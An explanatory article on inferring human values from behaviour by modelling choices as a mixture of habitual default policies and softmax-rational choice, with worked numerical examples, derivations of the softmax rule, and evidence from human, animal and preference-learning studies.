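# Modelling human behaviour as a mixture of default and rational policies when inferring human values

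## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reward learning, more often called inverse reinforcement learning by computer scientists, is the problem of working out what a person wants by watching what they do. It is closely related to revealed preference in economics, which infers people's tastes from their purchases. Social networks face a version of the problem whenever they use a person's past clicks to choose which posts to show next.

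In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the problem as determining "the reward function that an agent is optimizing", given measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment (wording as repeated in Ramachandran and Amir, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2007). Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), then derived three algorithms for when the observed behaviour is optimal.

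People seldom act perfectly rationally. They press the wrong button, order the usual, or copy whoever is ahead of them in the queue. One way to account for this is to model behaviour as a mixture of two policies. Some of the time the person follows a default, such as a habit or a social norm, and the rest of the time they tend to choose better options, with some error. An observer who roughly knows the default can then treat the actions it would have produced anyway as weaker evidence of what the person wants.

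How accurate the inferred motives need to be depends on what the inference is for. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a skilled driver can accept a wrong account of the driver's motives, as long as the machine copies the driving well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with trying to understand a person's preferences, where the inferred motives have to match the real ones as closely as possible.

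### Policies, rewards and Bayes' rule

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If someone takes an umbrella on nine rainy mornings out of ten, their policy gives taking an umbrella a probability of 0.9 when it rains. The policy describes what the person does, but not why they do it.

The why goes into a reward function, R, a numerical description of what a person wants that assigns a value to states or actions. Rewards alone do not settle what a sensible person would do, because actions have consequences later on. For that one needs the action value, Q, the total reward a person can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) gives the usual definition, which amounts to

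Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where s is the situation, a is the action, r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. E stands for the expected value, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. Suppose a visit to the dentist costs 1 today and spares the patient a toothache worth 5 at the next step, with γ = 0.9. The immediate reward is −1, but the action value is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, which beats staying at home at 0. An observer who looked only at immediate rewards would think the patient enjoyed drilling.

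The observer sees actions and wants to know R. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) P(R).

The prior, P(R), is how plausible the observer finds each reward function R before seeing anything. The likelihood, P(actions | R), is how probable the actions would be if R were what the person wanted. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, P(R | actions), up to a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. The observer can ignore this constant when only comparing reward functions with each other. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a whole distribution over reward functions because a typical set of observations holds too little information to single out one.

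A reward function alone does not assign probabilities to actions. Defining a likelihood also requires an assumption about how people act on what they want, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the person tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that stays the same over time. They made the probability of each action grow exponentially with its action value, and multiplied these probabilities across the observed actions. Their model allowed for mistakes, but they explicitly ruled out a person who sometimes acts at random to explore, and so left out the simplest kind of default policy.

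Bayes' rule doesn't require a particular model of the person. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the framework as flexible on this point, since each model gives a different likelihood. This flexibility is convenient for the programmer, but it also means that two observers who assume different models can watch the same person, apply the rule correctly, and disagree about what that person wants.

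### One choice, opposite conclusions

A commuter can walk home from the station by the road or through the park. She once told a colleague that she likes the park, so he starts with a probability of 0.7 that she prefers the park and 0.3 that she prefers the road. That evening he sees her take the road.

Suppose he believes that she chooses well, taking the route she prefers nine times out of ten. The probability that she takes the road is then 0.9 if she prefers it and 0.1 if she prefers the park. Under Bayes' rule, the weight is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for preferring the road and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for preferring the park, so his probability that she prefers the road rises from 0.30 to about 0.79. He concludes that her remark about the park was small talk.

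Suppose instead that he believes she walks home out of habit, and takes the road nine times out of ten whatever she prefers. The road then has a probability of 0.9 under both reward functions, so the likelihoods cancel. His probability that she prefers the road stays at 0.30, and he still thinks she would rather be in the park.

The longer the two colleagues watch her, the more they disagree. After seeing her take the road on three evenings, the colleague who assumes she chooses well is more than 99% sure that she prefers it, while the colleague who assumes she acts out of habit has not changed their estimate and never will.

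*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. In another example, an agent in a small simulated town eats at a donut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on one. Counting meals would suggest that the agent prefers donuts. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pull towards immediate rewards that can make people abandon their own plans on the way, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without that pull inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

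A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than a coin toss, though the case for the café gets stronger the less random error the observer expects. Still, people seem to reason in a similar way. When Evans and colleagues showed 120 people walks of this kind and asked them to rate explanations, the highest-rated ones involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. It helped that the participants had already seen two outings that suggested a liking for the café. Temptation is a different failing from habit, but both enter the calculation through the likelihood.

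The same difficulty arises with language models. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, note that a model that looks selfish in a game may only be failing to plan ahead. They therefore used three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good to estimate both what each model valued and how it turned those values into choices. This predicted unseen choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and what they learned in one game helped somewhat to predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played. Better prediction is encouraging, but as the example of the smoker shows, it does not guarantee that the inferred values are right.

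### The mixture formula

Most people sometimes choose carefully and sometimes act from habit. If the commuter acts from habit on half her evenings and chooses on the other half, she takes the road with probability 0.9 if she prefers it and 0.5 if she prefers the park. Seeing her take the road one evening then raises the colleague's probability that she prefers it from 0.30 to about 0.44, so he still thinks she more likely prefers the park.

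The general form of this compromise is

π(a) = ν π0(a) + (1 − ν) softmax(βQ)(a).

Here π(a) is the probability that the person takes action a. The default policy, π0, describes what the person does without weighing outcomes, whether from a random slip, a habit, a norm or an imitated pattern. The mixing weight, ν, is the probability that an action comes from the default policy.

The remaining weight, 1 − ν, goes to the softmax-rational policy, which many authors call Boltzmann-rational. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), so better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices favour better actions. At β = 0 the person picks uniformly at random, and in the limit of infinite β they always take the best action. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes this rule as the standard model of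 noisy choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from a few axioms.

For each action, the person follows habit with probability ν and otherwise compares the options. The observer sees the action but not which of the two produced it. If the habit is the same whatever the person wants, the reward function affects behaviour only through Q, so the observer can learn about the person's wants only from the actions they chose by comparing options.

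Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, state the formula in this form as part of an AI system's model of the people around it. They use the psychological labels "system 1" for habitual behaviour and "system 2" for deliberate choice, and let ν, β and the default policy vary with the situation and the person's goal. Their AI uses the formula to predict how a person would act under each of many possible goals, without trying to find out which goal the person actually has. Inverse reward learning has to use the formula in the other direction, to infer what people want from their actions. In the follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the same mixture appears only as an example of how one might model human behaviour.

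The mixture formula combines older ideas. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) credits both the softmax rule and a simpler one, the ε-greedy policy, to Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning. An ε-greedy agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. This is a special case of the mixture formula, with ν = ε, a uniformly random default and an infinite β.

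Papers differ on which part the weight multiplies, which makes their numbers harder to compare. Heitzig and Potham apply their weight, ν, to the default policy. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), a design for simulated people, applies its main weight to goal-directed control and one minus that weight to habit, so a person who is 60% habit has a weight of 0.4. Its weights also multiply two scores, a rescaled action value and a "habit strength", and it is not obvious that they can be read as probabilities. Abels and colleagues use separate weights for lapses, which are choices unrelated to the options' values, and for decisions that look only one step ahead.

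### A person at a drinks machine

Suppose a machine has three buttons, for coffee, tea and water. The person using it wants tea, so tea has an action value of 1 and the other drinks have 0. (The choice ends once the drink arrives, so there are no later rewards to add.) The person acts out of habit 60% of the time, so ν = 0.6, and then presses coffee with probability 0.8 and tea and water with probability 0.1 each. The rest of the time, the person weighs the options, with β = 2.

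For the softmax part, exp(2 × 1) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, which gives tea a share of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or about 0.787. The probability of pressing coffee is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.107, and the probabilities for the other two buttons are calculated the same way.

| Button | Action value Q | Default policy (habit) | Softmax-rational policy (β = 2) | Mixture (ν = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
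| Coffee | 0 | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.523 |
| Tea | 1 | 0.1 | 0.787 | 0.375 |
| Water | 0 | 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.103 |

The person wants tea but presses coffee more than half the time. Anyone who counted cups and assumed that people mostly get what they want would wrongly infer that the person prefers coffee and stock the machine with it.

An observer who knows about the habit can do better, even from a single press. Suppose the observer knows π0, β and ν, and initially gives coffee, tea and water each a one-third chance of being what the person wants. The probability that the person presses coffee is about 0.795 if they want coffee and 0.523 if they want one of the other two, so a coffee press raises the probability that they want coffee to only 0.43. The probability that they press tea is 0.375 if they want tea and 0.103 otherwise, so a tea press raises the probability that they want tea to 0.65. The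 tea press is more informative because it goes against the habit, which alone would rarely have produced it. An observer who was wrong about the habit, or about how often it takes over, would calculate different probabilities from the same press.

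## Choices that favour better options but contain errors

When the person at the drinks machine weighed the options, they followed a softmax-rational policy with β = 2. Written out in full, the probability of choosing action a is

π(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. With tea still worth 1 and the other drinks 0, changing β alone gives these probabilities:

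| β | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the sum and leaves

π(a) / π(b) = exp(β(Q(a) − Q(b))).

The odds of choosing one action over another therefore depend only on the gap between their values. Adding 10 to the value of every drink leaves the odds unchanged. At β = 2, widening the gap between two drinks by 1 multiplies the odds of choosing the better one by about 7.4.

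This makes errors rare when a lot is at stake. Suppose a fault makes the coffee taste of cleaning fluid, lowering its value from 0 to −3. At β = 2, the chance of choosing coffee after weighing the options falls from 0.107 to about 0.0003, or once in 3,400 presses. An ε-greedy chooser would press coffee by mistake as often as before, and so would someone whose finger slips. This is one reason to model lapses separately.

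*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* proves that an agent's expected reward never falls as β rises, and that the shortfall from perfect choice is at most log(number of actions) / (β(1 − γ)). For a single choice among three drinks at β = 2, with no later rewards, this limit is 0.55 and the actual shortfall is 0.21.

### Three derivations

People don't compute exponentials when choosing a drink, so the formula needs another justification. The oldest comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who suggested in 1927 that a person's liking for each option fluctuates and that they pick whichever they like best at that moment. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveys how economists developed this idea, called the random utility model. In the notation used here, the person's momentary liking for action a is Q(a) plus random noise divided by β.

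Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. The softmax formula needs a slightly different one, the Gumbel distribution, in which the noise falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Suppose the noise on action a happens to be x. Action b then loses to a if its own noise is below x + β(Q(a) − Q(b)). Multiplying the probabilities of this for all the rival actions, and averaging over x, gives

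1 / Σ_b exp(β(Q(b) − Q(a))),

which is the softmax formula rearranged. At β = 2 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.64, against tea's advantage of 1.

The premise is that the noise is independent across options and follows a Gumbel distribution. Yellott (1977) showed in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that other noise distributions produce the same choice rule if people only choose between two options, but that only the Gumbel does so with three or more.

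In this account, the person always takes what they like most at the time, so what looks like a mistake is a temporary preference for coffee. McFadden also points out that a single person who draws new tastes at every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed tastes. An observer who pools the presses of a whole office and estimates one β from them may therefore be measuring how much colleagues' tastes in drinks differ rather than how carelessly they choose.

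Softmax can also be derived from the observer's limited knowledge. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for something good enough instead of searching for the best. If an observer knows only how far a person's average reward falls short of the best possible, many policies fit. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, which has the largest value of −Σ π(a) log π(a). Maximising this with a Lagrange multiplier β on the average reward gives log π(a) = βQ(a) + constant, which is softmax. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, introduces the model in much this way. A smaller shortfall means a larger β, and the tea drinker's shortfall of 0.213 corresponds to β = 2.

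This argument rests on very few assumptions about the person, so it supports few conclusions about them. Someone who presses tea 78.7% of the time and coffee the rest of the time has the same average reward. Maximum entropy splits the errors evenly between coffee and water only because the average reward gives no reason to favour either. An observer who knows which mistakes the person tends to make has a reason to split them differently.

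*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives a related argument, taken from Ortega and Braun, that is based on the chooser's limitations. Softmax is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and can put only limited effort, set by β, into finding out which are good.

In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options become available, a rule called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He showed that each option's probability must then be proportional to some positive score, but the rule doesn't specify how that score depends on value.

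*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* settles this by requiring that the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the gap in their values, and that better actions be more likely. The odds of tea over water must equal the odds of tea over coffee times the odds of coffee over water, while the gaps in value add. The function ψ that turns gaps into odds must therefore satisfy ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂), and the only increasing functions that do are exponentials, exp(βd). The argument needs at least three actions because it compares two of them through a third.

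The paper proposes the axiom as a rule for designing agents and does not settle whether people obey it. The axiom suits an agent whose actions are genuinely separate options, because engineers can then add or remove an action without recalibrating the rest. The paper also suggests checking whether the odds between two fixed actions change when other actions are added or removed.

Quite sensible behaviour can fail this check. In the paper's example, an agent unsure what its options are worth draws a guess for each and takes the highest, a method called Thompson sampling. Option a is worth 2 or 5 and option b is worth 0 or 4, with even chances for each. The agent picks a over b three times as often. When a third option worth exactly 3 is added, the agent picks a only twice as often as b. The guesses are independent, as in the random utility model, but they don't have a Gumbel distribution.

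The paper lists six earlier derivations of the softmax formula, from economics, psychology and information theory, and presents their agreement as a sign of the formula's importance. The independence axiom links three of them, so they are less separate than they look. In any softmax policy with fixed values, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If adding options does change people's odds, each derivation must have at least one wrong premise.

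### Single actions and whole routes

Most behaviour comes in sequences, and a modeller can apply the softmax rule to each step or to the sequence as a whole. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, write the whole-sequence version as

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × total discounted reward),

where a trajectory is a complete run of situations and actions. The two versions can give different predictions for the same person.

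Suppose a walker can take the main road, worth 1.8, or a short cut with a fork in it. The short cut is worth 2 if they turn correctly at the fork and 0 if they turn wrongly. Assume β = 1 and no discounting.

Applying the rule step by step requires an action value, Q, for the short cut, and Cundy and Filan describe two ways to calculate it. If the walker assumes they will turn the right way, Q is 2 and they take the short cut with probability 0.55. If they allow for a 12% chance of turning the wrong way, Q drops to 1.76 and the probability to 0.49.

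Applying the rule to the three complete routes gives the short cut a probability of 0.58. Two of the routes begin with the short cut, and even the bad one adds to its probability. In this version, the possibility of getting lost makes the short cut more likely to be chosen.

A step-by-step policy can reproduce that result if the value of every future choice includes a bonus equal to the entropy of that choice, divided by β. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* derives this bonus from further axioms and interprets it as the value of being able to choose. The bonus is reasonable for an agent that may learn something and change its mind, but less plausible for a walker who would prefer a path without a fork.

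People also plan in chunks larger than a single step. Cundy and Filan imagine someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking a taxi, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. An observer who assumes the person compared every possible journey might conclude that they enjoy taxi rides. In Cundy and Filan's model, people use the softmax rule to choose among familiar multi-step skills as well as single actions. The observer sees only the steps, so must add up the probabilities of all the sequences of skills that could have produced them, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially. On records of Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another, allowing for such skills made the model much better at predicting where players were heading.

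### Red buses and blue buses

A commuter is indifferent between a red bus and a train, and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The softmax formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the predicted chance of taking a bus rises from one half to two thirds, even though the commuter's only new choice is the colour of the bus. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's rule in 1960, and economists call it the duplicates problem.

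*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version with three colours of bus. The traveller picks any one bus over the train 60% of the time. When all three buses are running, the traveller takes each of them 20% of the time and the train 40%. Softmax would keep each bus one and a half times as likely as the train, which would leave the train with 18%.

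Replacing the exponential with another function wouldn't help, because any formula that depends only on the average value of each option has the same problem. McFadden shows this with an example of a choice among two bicycles and a pony. The formula also has to account for which options resemble each other.

Softmax predicts that adding a second coffee button raises the total probability of choosing coffee. How inaccurate this is depends on the source of the errors. If people press the wrong button by accident, some of those presses would land on the second coffee button, so the total should rise. If the errors come from changes in how much people want coffee, the appeal of both buttons changes together, and the second button should make almost no difference.

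Several repairs group similar options together. In the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, the person first picks an attribute using Luce's rule and then picks an option that has it. If "bus" has a score of 3 and "train" a score of 2, the person picks a bus 60% of the time, and three colours of bus get 20% each. But the attributes that matter depend on the person. Someone who cares about colour doesn't regard a red bus and a blue bus as duplicates, so the observer has to infer the grouping from the person's choices.

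The nested logit model sorts actions into groups and applies softmax between the groups and within each one. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* recommends it for cases such as a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase each other. Plain softmax would give the ten paraphrases together about 91% of the probability.

Movement makes the problem worse, because between any two paths there are countless others that hardly differ from them. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides each path's softmax score by a measure of how many similar paths it has. The researchers tested this on people recruited online, who chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the one already there.

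| | Share going left with three routes on the right |
|---|---|
| Softmax prediction | 23% |
| LESS prediction | 47.5% |
| What people did | 41% |

Softmax's prediction was far from the observed result, and the difference was statistically significant. The result did not differ significantly from LESS's prediction, but this is fairly weak support because the second group had only 37 people. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the others, which neither model predicted.

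The mistake also affects what an observer infers. An observer who assumes softmax learns too little from a demonstrated path with many near-duplicates, because softmax gives that path a low probability, and too much from a path with few neighbours. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, softmax and LESS. The inferred preferences were more accurate when the observer assumed whichever model had produced the data, so LESS is an improvement only where people treat similar paths as one option.

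In another experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. An arm can move in too many ways to list, so the software compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave steadier conclusions than softmax from a single demonstration with samples of up to 100 alternatives, and about equally steady ones with 300 or more. When all 12 people's demonstrations were pooled, softmax was steadier. Neither result shows which conclusions were correct, because the participants' real preferences were unknown.

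### Errors that people repeat

The softmax model treats each error as independent of earlier ones, but people tend to repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a person who can walk to work by several routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the best. If the observer already knows what the person values, the softmax model still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first. Past actions can change the model's predictions only by changing the estimated reward, which is fixed in this case.

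Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the softmax rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. The person draws a policy at random, with better ones more likely, and then keeps to it. Each action the observer sees is evidence about which policy the person drew.

In a much simpler version, suppose there are only two routes, A worth 0 and B worth 1, and two possible policies, one that takes A on 90% of days and one that takes B on 90% of days. If J is the average reward per day and β = 2, the policy that favours B starts with a probability of 0.83, and the chance of seeing A on the first day is 0.23. The predicted chance of another trip along A rises to 0.62 after one such trip and 0.90 after four. A model with independent errors that also started at 0.23 would still give 0.23 after four trips.

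The full version has to cover every possible policy, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated it with a neural network. They sampled 50,000 policies from this network, ran each one, and trained a second network on the results to predict a player's next action from the previous ones. This process used no human data, but it did require knowing the reward.

They then tested the Boltzmann policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. The recordings lasted about three minutes each and covered three kitchen layouts. In all three, the ordinary softmax model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted them nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people playing the same layouts.

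The comparison somewhat disadvantages softmax. Most of the players' actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model could score well by predicting "stay" often. Softmax predicted better when those actions were removed, although it still came last of the three. Laidlaw and Dragan also set β to 10 for both models without fitting it to the players. A β fitted to the same recordings could not have predicted worse than random guessing, which is equivalent to β = 0.

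The advantage also depends on how consistent the modeller expects people to be. Before taking rewards into account, Laidlaw and Dragan gave more weight to policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. The predictions got worse when they weakened this assumption. A version that used the assumption but no information about rewards seemed almost as good as the full model until they removed the "stay" actions. It then predicted poorly, which suggests that the information about rewards did help.

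Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward learning too, but they left that for later work. Reward learning is harder because the reward is unknown, so four trips along route A could reflect a preference, as with the commuter's road home.

### Wanting more or choosing better

The softmax formula contains β and Q only as the product βQ. Tea worth 1 with β = 2 gives the same probabilities as tea worth 2 with β = 1, or tea worth 10 with β = 0.2. An observer could not tell these cases apart, however many presses they saw. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* concludes that any claim about the right β is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

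Modellers usually deal with this by convention. Bierlaire, in *Logit with multiple alternatives*, sets the scale of the noise to 1, which amounts to fixing β and estimating the scale of the values from the data. This is harmless when predicting one person's choices among the same options, but it causes trouble when comparing people. Suppose one person presses tea 79% of the time and another presses it 99% of the time. If β is fixed at 2 for both, the second person seems to want tea two and a half times as much. If tea is instead worth 1 to both, the second person is choosing more carefully, with β = 5. The difference matters to someone deciding whose favourite drink to stock.

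Letting β vary between situations, as people's skill and attention do, adds to the ambiguity. Lerner notes that with data from a single person, nothing in such a model identifies which set of numbers represents rewards and which represents rationality. Lerner suggests observing several people given the same task and assuming that they share a reward function but differ in where they make mistakes. Even then, doubling every reward and halving every β would leave the predictions unchanged.

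## What people do by default: slips, habits, norms and imitation

The softmax rule gives errors almost no probability when one option is far better than another, but people still make them, for example by pressing the wrong button. The default policy, π0, has to account for such behaviour. It can represent at least four things: a random slip, a habit, a social norm, or a pattern imitated from recorded behaviour. The mixture formula represents them all in the same way, but they differ in how much they reveal about what a person wants.

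### Slips

Psychologists who study perception have long had to deal with slips. In a typical experiment, a faint pattern appears in one of two places, the participant says which, and the experimenter varies the contrast. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give the probability of a correct answer at contrast x as

ψ(x) = g + (1 − g − λ)F(x).

F rises from 0 to 1 as the pattern gets easier to see, and g is the chance of guessing correctly without seeing the pattern, here one half. The lapse rate, λ, is how often people answer wrongly even when the pattern is perfectly clear. With two possible answers, this equation is the mixture formula with ν = 2λ, because half of blind guesses are right.

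Lapse rates are usually low. Wichmann and Hill cap the lapse rate, λ, at 0.06, on the grounds that a participant who lapses more often needs encouragement or replacing. But ignoring even one lapse can badly distort the estimated curve. In their example, a participant answers the first 49 of 50 questions in the easiest block correctly, then blinks on the last one, guesses, and gets it wrong. If the experimenter assumes that people never lapse, the estimated slope of the curve, which measures how quickly performance improves with contrast, drops from 1.045 to 0.560. If λ is allowed to vary, its estimate is 0.014 and the slope is 1.062.

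The slope drops because a model without lapses gives an error on a very easy question almost no probability, so fitting flattens the whole curve to make that one error more probable. The slope plays much the same role as β does in models of choice, so a single error on an easy question, caused by a blink, can make a careful person look careless.

Allowing for lapses doesn't completely remove bias from the estimates. Wichmann and Hill claimed that it left them "essentially unbiased", but Prins tried to reproduce this in 2012 and found systematic biases, especially in experiments that adapt the difficulty as they go.

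Economists call a slip a tremble. Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments*, define it as a decision made completely at random, and discuss statistical tests for whether a set of choices between two options contains trembles. Some people presumably tremble more than others, but a common method for estimating how many people play each strategy in a repeated game assumes a single rate for everyone. Bland (2025), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, extends the method to let the rates differ.

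The same idea appears in AI training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare pairs of short clips showing a simulated robot or a video game, and inferred a reward function from the answers. They assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time and otherwise followed the softmax rule:

P(prefers clip A) = 0.9 × softmax + 0.05.

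Their reason was that people make some mistakes at a steady rate, however much better one clip is than the other. Suppose clip A is better by 10 units of reward, with β = 1. Under softmax alone, someone has a 1 in 22,000 chance of preferring clip B, so one such answer would greatly change the inferred rewards. With the extra term the chance is 1 in 20, and inattention can explain the answer. The term seems sensible for contractors who judged hundreds or thousands of pairs at three to five seconds each.

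The 10% figure is less well justified. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose it, and describes a version that estimates the rate from the data. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated human teachers, instead reverses the teacher's answer with probability ε. Reversing 5% of answers has the same effect as randomising 10%, since half of the random answers match what the teacher would have said.

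Overall error rates are higher. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites an earlier study in which people's answers were wrong 12% to 37% of the time. Many of those errors may have come from close comparisons, where softmax already predicts mistakes, so the lapse rate may be lower.

Uniform slips carry no information about what the person wants, but they do limited damage because they add the same amount to the probability of every option. If 60% of the presses at the drinks machine were random slips instead of habit, the person who wants tea would press tea with probability 0.515, and coffee and water with probability 0.243 each. The preference would look weaker, but tea would still come first. The coffee habit was more misleading because it favoured one wrong answer.

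### Slips that come in runs

The mixture formula treats the source of each action as an independent draw, like the toss of a weighted coin. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, tested this assumption on 37 mice. Each mouse saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to indicate the side, earning water for correct answers.

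The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, in which the animal is in one of several unobserved states on each trial and its current state affects its state on the next. Independent lapses are the special case in which the current state doesn't affect the next one.

Three states described the mice well. In one, the mouse was engaged and its choices closely followed the pattern. In the other two, it was biased, mostly turning the wheel left in one and right in the other. The median mouse stayed engaged for about 24 trials at a time and biased for 12 or 13, whereas independent lapses at a rate of 20% would last 1.25 trials on average. One mouse was 80% accurate overall, with 90% accuracy while engaged and about 60% the rest of the time.

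The three-state model outperformed the independent-lapse model for every mouse, though it predicted choices only 2.8% more accurately on average. Response times are stronger evidence that the states are real. They differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 mice, even though the model was fitted without them.

In *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026) found one engaged state and two biased states in mice doing a different task. Inactivating parts of the cortex tended to make mice in the engaged state more biased and mice in a biased state less biased.

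Ashwood and colleagues show that independent lapses and lasting ones can produce exactly the same curve of choices against signal strength. An experimenter who only counted errors could therefore miss the difference, which appears in the order of the errors.

The evidence for people is weaker. Ashwood and colleagues applied their method to 27 people who judged which of two sets of moving dots moved more coherently. A model with two or three lasting states fitted 24 of them better than a model with independent lapses, and the median number of switches between states was six per session. But the improvement was small, at 0.013 bits per trial, compared with 0.09 for the mouse they describe in most detail. People were fairly engaged in both of the main states but leaned towards one answer in the first and the other answer in the second, so the switches seem more like changes in bias than lapses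 in attention.

In *Dynamic noise estimation*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) looked for lasting inattention in four published datasets from people and animals. They compared a model with a constant rate of random choices to one that switches between an engaged state and a random state. The switching model fitted significantly better on a foraging task and a gambling task, but not on a memory task or a planning task.

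Allowing for random spells made little difference for most individuals, because they spent little time in the random state, but it mattered a lot for a few. One person's accuracy fell to chance level around trial 350, which a constant lapse rate could not capture. On the gambling task, allowing for these spells also raised the estimates of β, presumably because the softmax part was no longer fitted to the choices made during them.

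When a spell of habit or deliberate choice lasts for several actions, repeating an action tells an observer less about what the person wants. Suppose the person at the drinks machine presses coffee five times in a row, and the observer starts with equal probabilities for the three drinks. If the person can switch between habit and deliberate choice from one press to the next, the probability that they want coffee rises to 0.80. If all five presses come from habit (with probability 0.6) or all five from deliberate choice (with probability 0.4), it rises to 0.45, barely more than the 0.43 from a single press.

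An animal may also seem disengaged because it wants something else. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, model behaviour as a series of modes, each with its own reward function. A hungry mouse may rush towards food, then look for a quiet spot to rest once it has eaten. Treating the resting as a lapse would discard evidence of what the mouse values.

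### Habits

Psychologists often explain habits by Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that actions leading to a reward become more likely. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the usual model, in which a habitual system keeps an estimate of the average reward from each action (model-free learning). A planning system learns where each action leads and uses this to decide what to do (model-based learning).

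Looking up the average of past rewards takes little effort, but the average adapts slowly. If an engineer swaps the buttons on the drinks machine, someone who plans can read the new labels and adjust at once, while someone who relies on past rewards adjusts only after getting a few wrong drinks.

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task to measure how much people rely on each system. Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning*, used a version adapted for rats. The rat first chooses between two ports by poking its nose into one. For example, the left port might lead to outcome port A 80% of the time and outcome port B 20% of the time, while the right port does the reverse. One outcome port gives the rat a drink on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the better port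 changes without warning.

Trials with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose the rat chooses left, unexpectedly ends up at B, and gets a drink. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left, because going left led to a reward. A planner becomes more likely to choose right, because B now looks good and the right port usually leads there.

| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
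|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats the choice | Repeats the choice |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats the choice | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats the choice |

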